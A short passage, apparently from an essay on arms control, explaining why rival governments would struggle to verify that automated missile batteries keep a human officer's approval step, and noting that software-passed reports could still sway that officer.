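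Each government would also find it hard to verify the other's compliance. A missile battery that waits for an officer's approval looks the same from a satellite as one that doesn't, and either side could remove the approval step with a software update. Inspectors could watch exercises and examine records of past decisions, but both armies would then have to show a rival how their systems work. Even if both sides complied, State B could still influence the officer through the reports that the software passes on.
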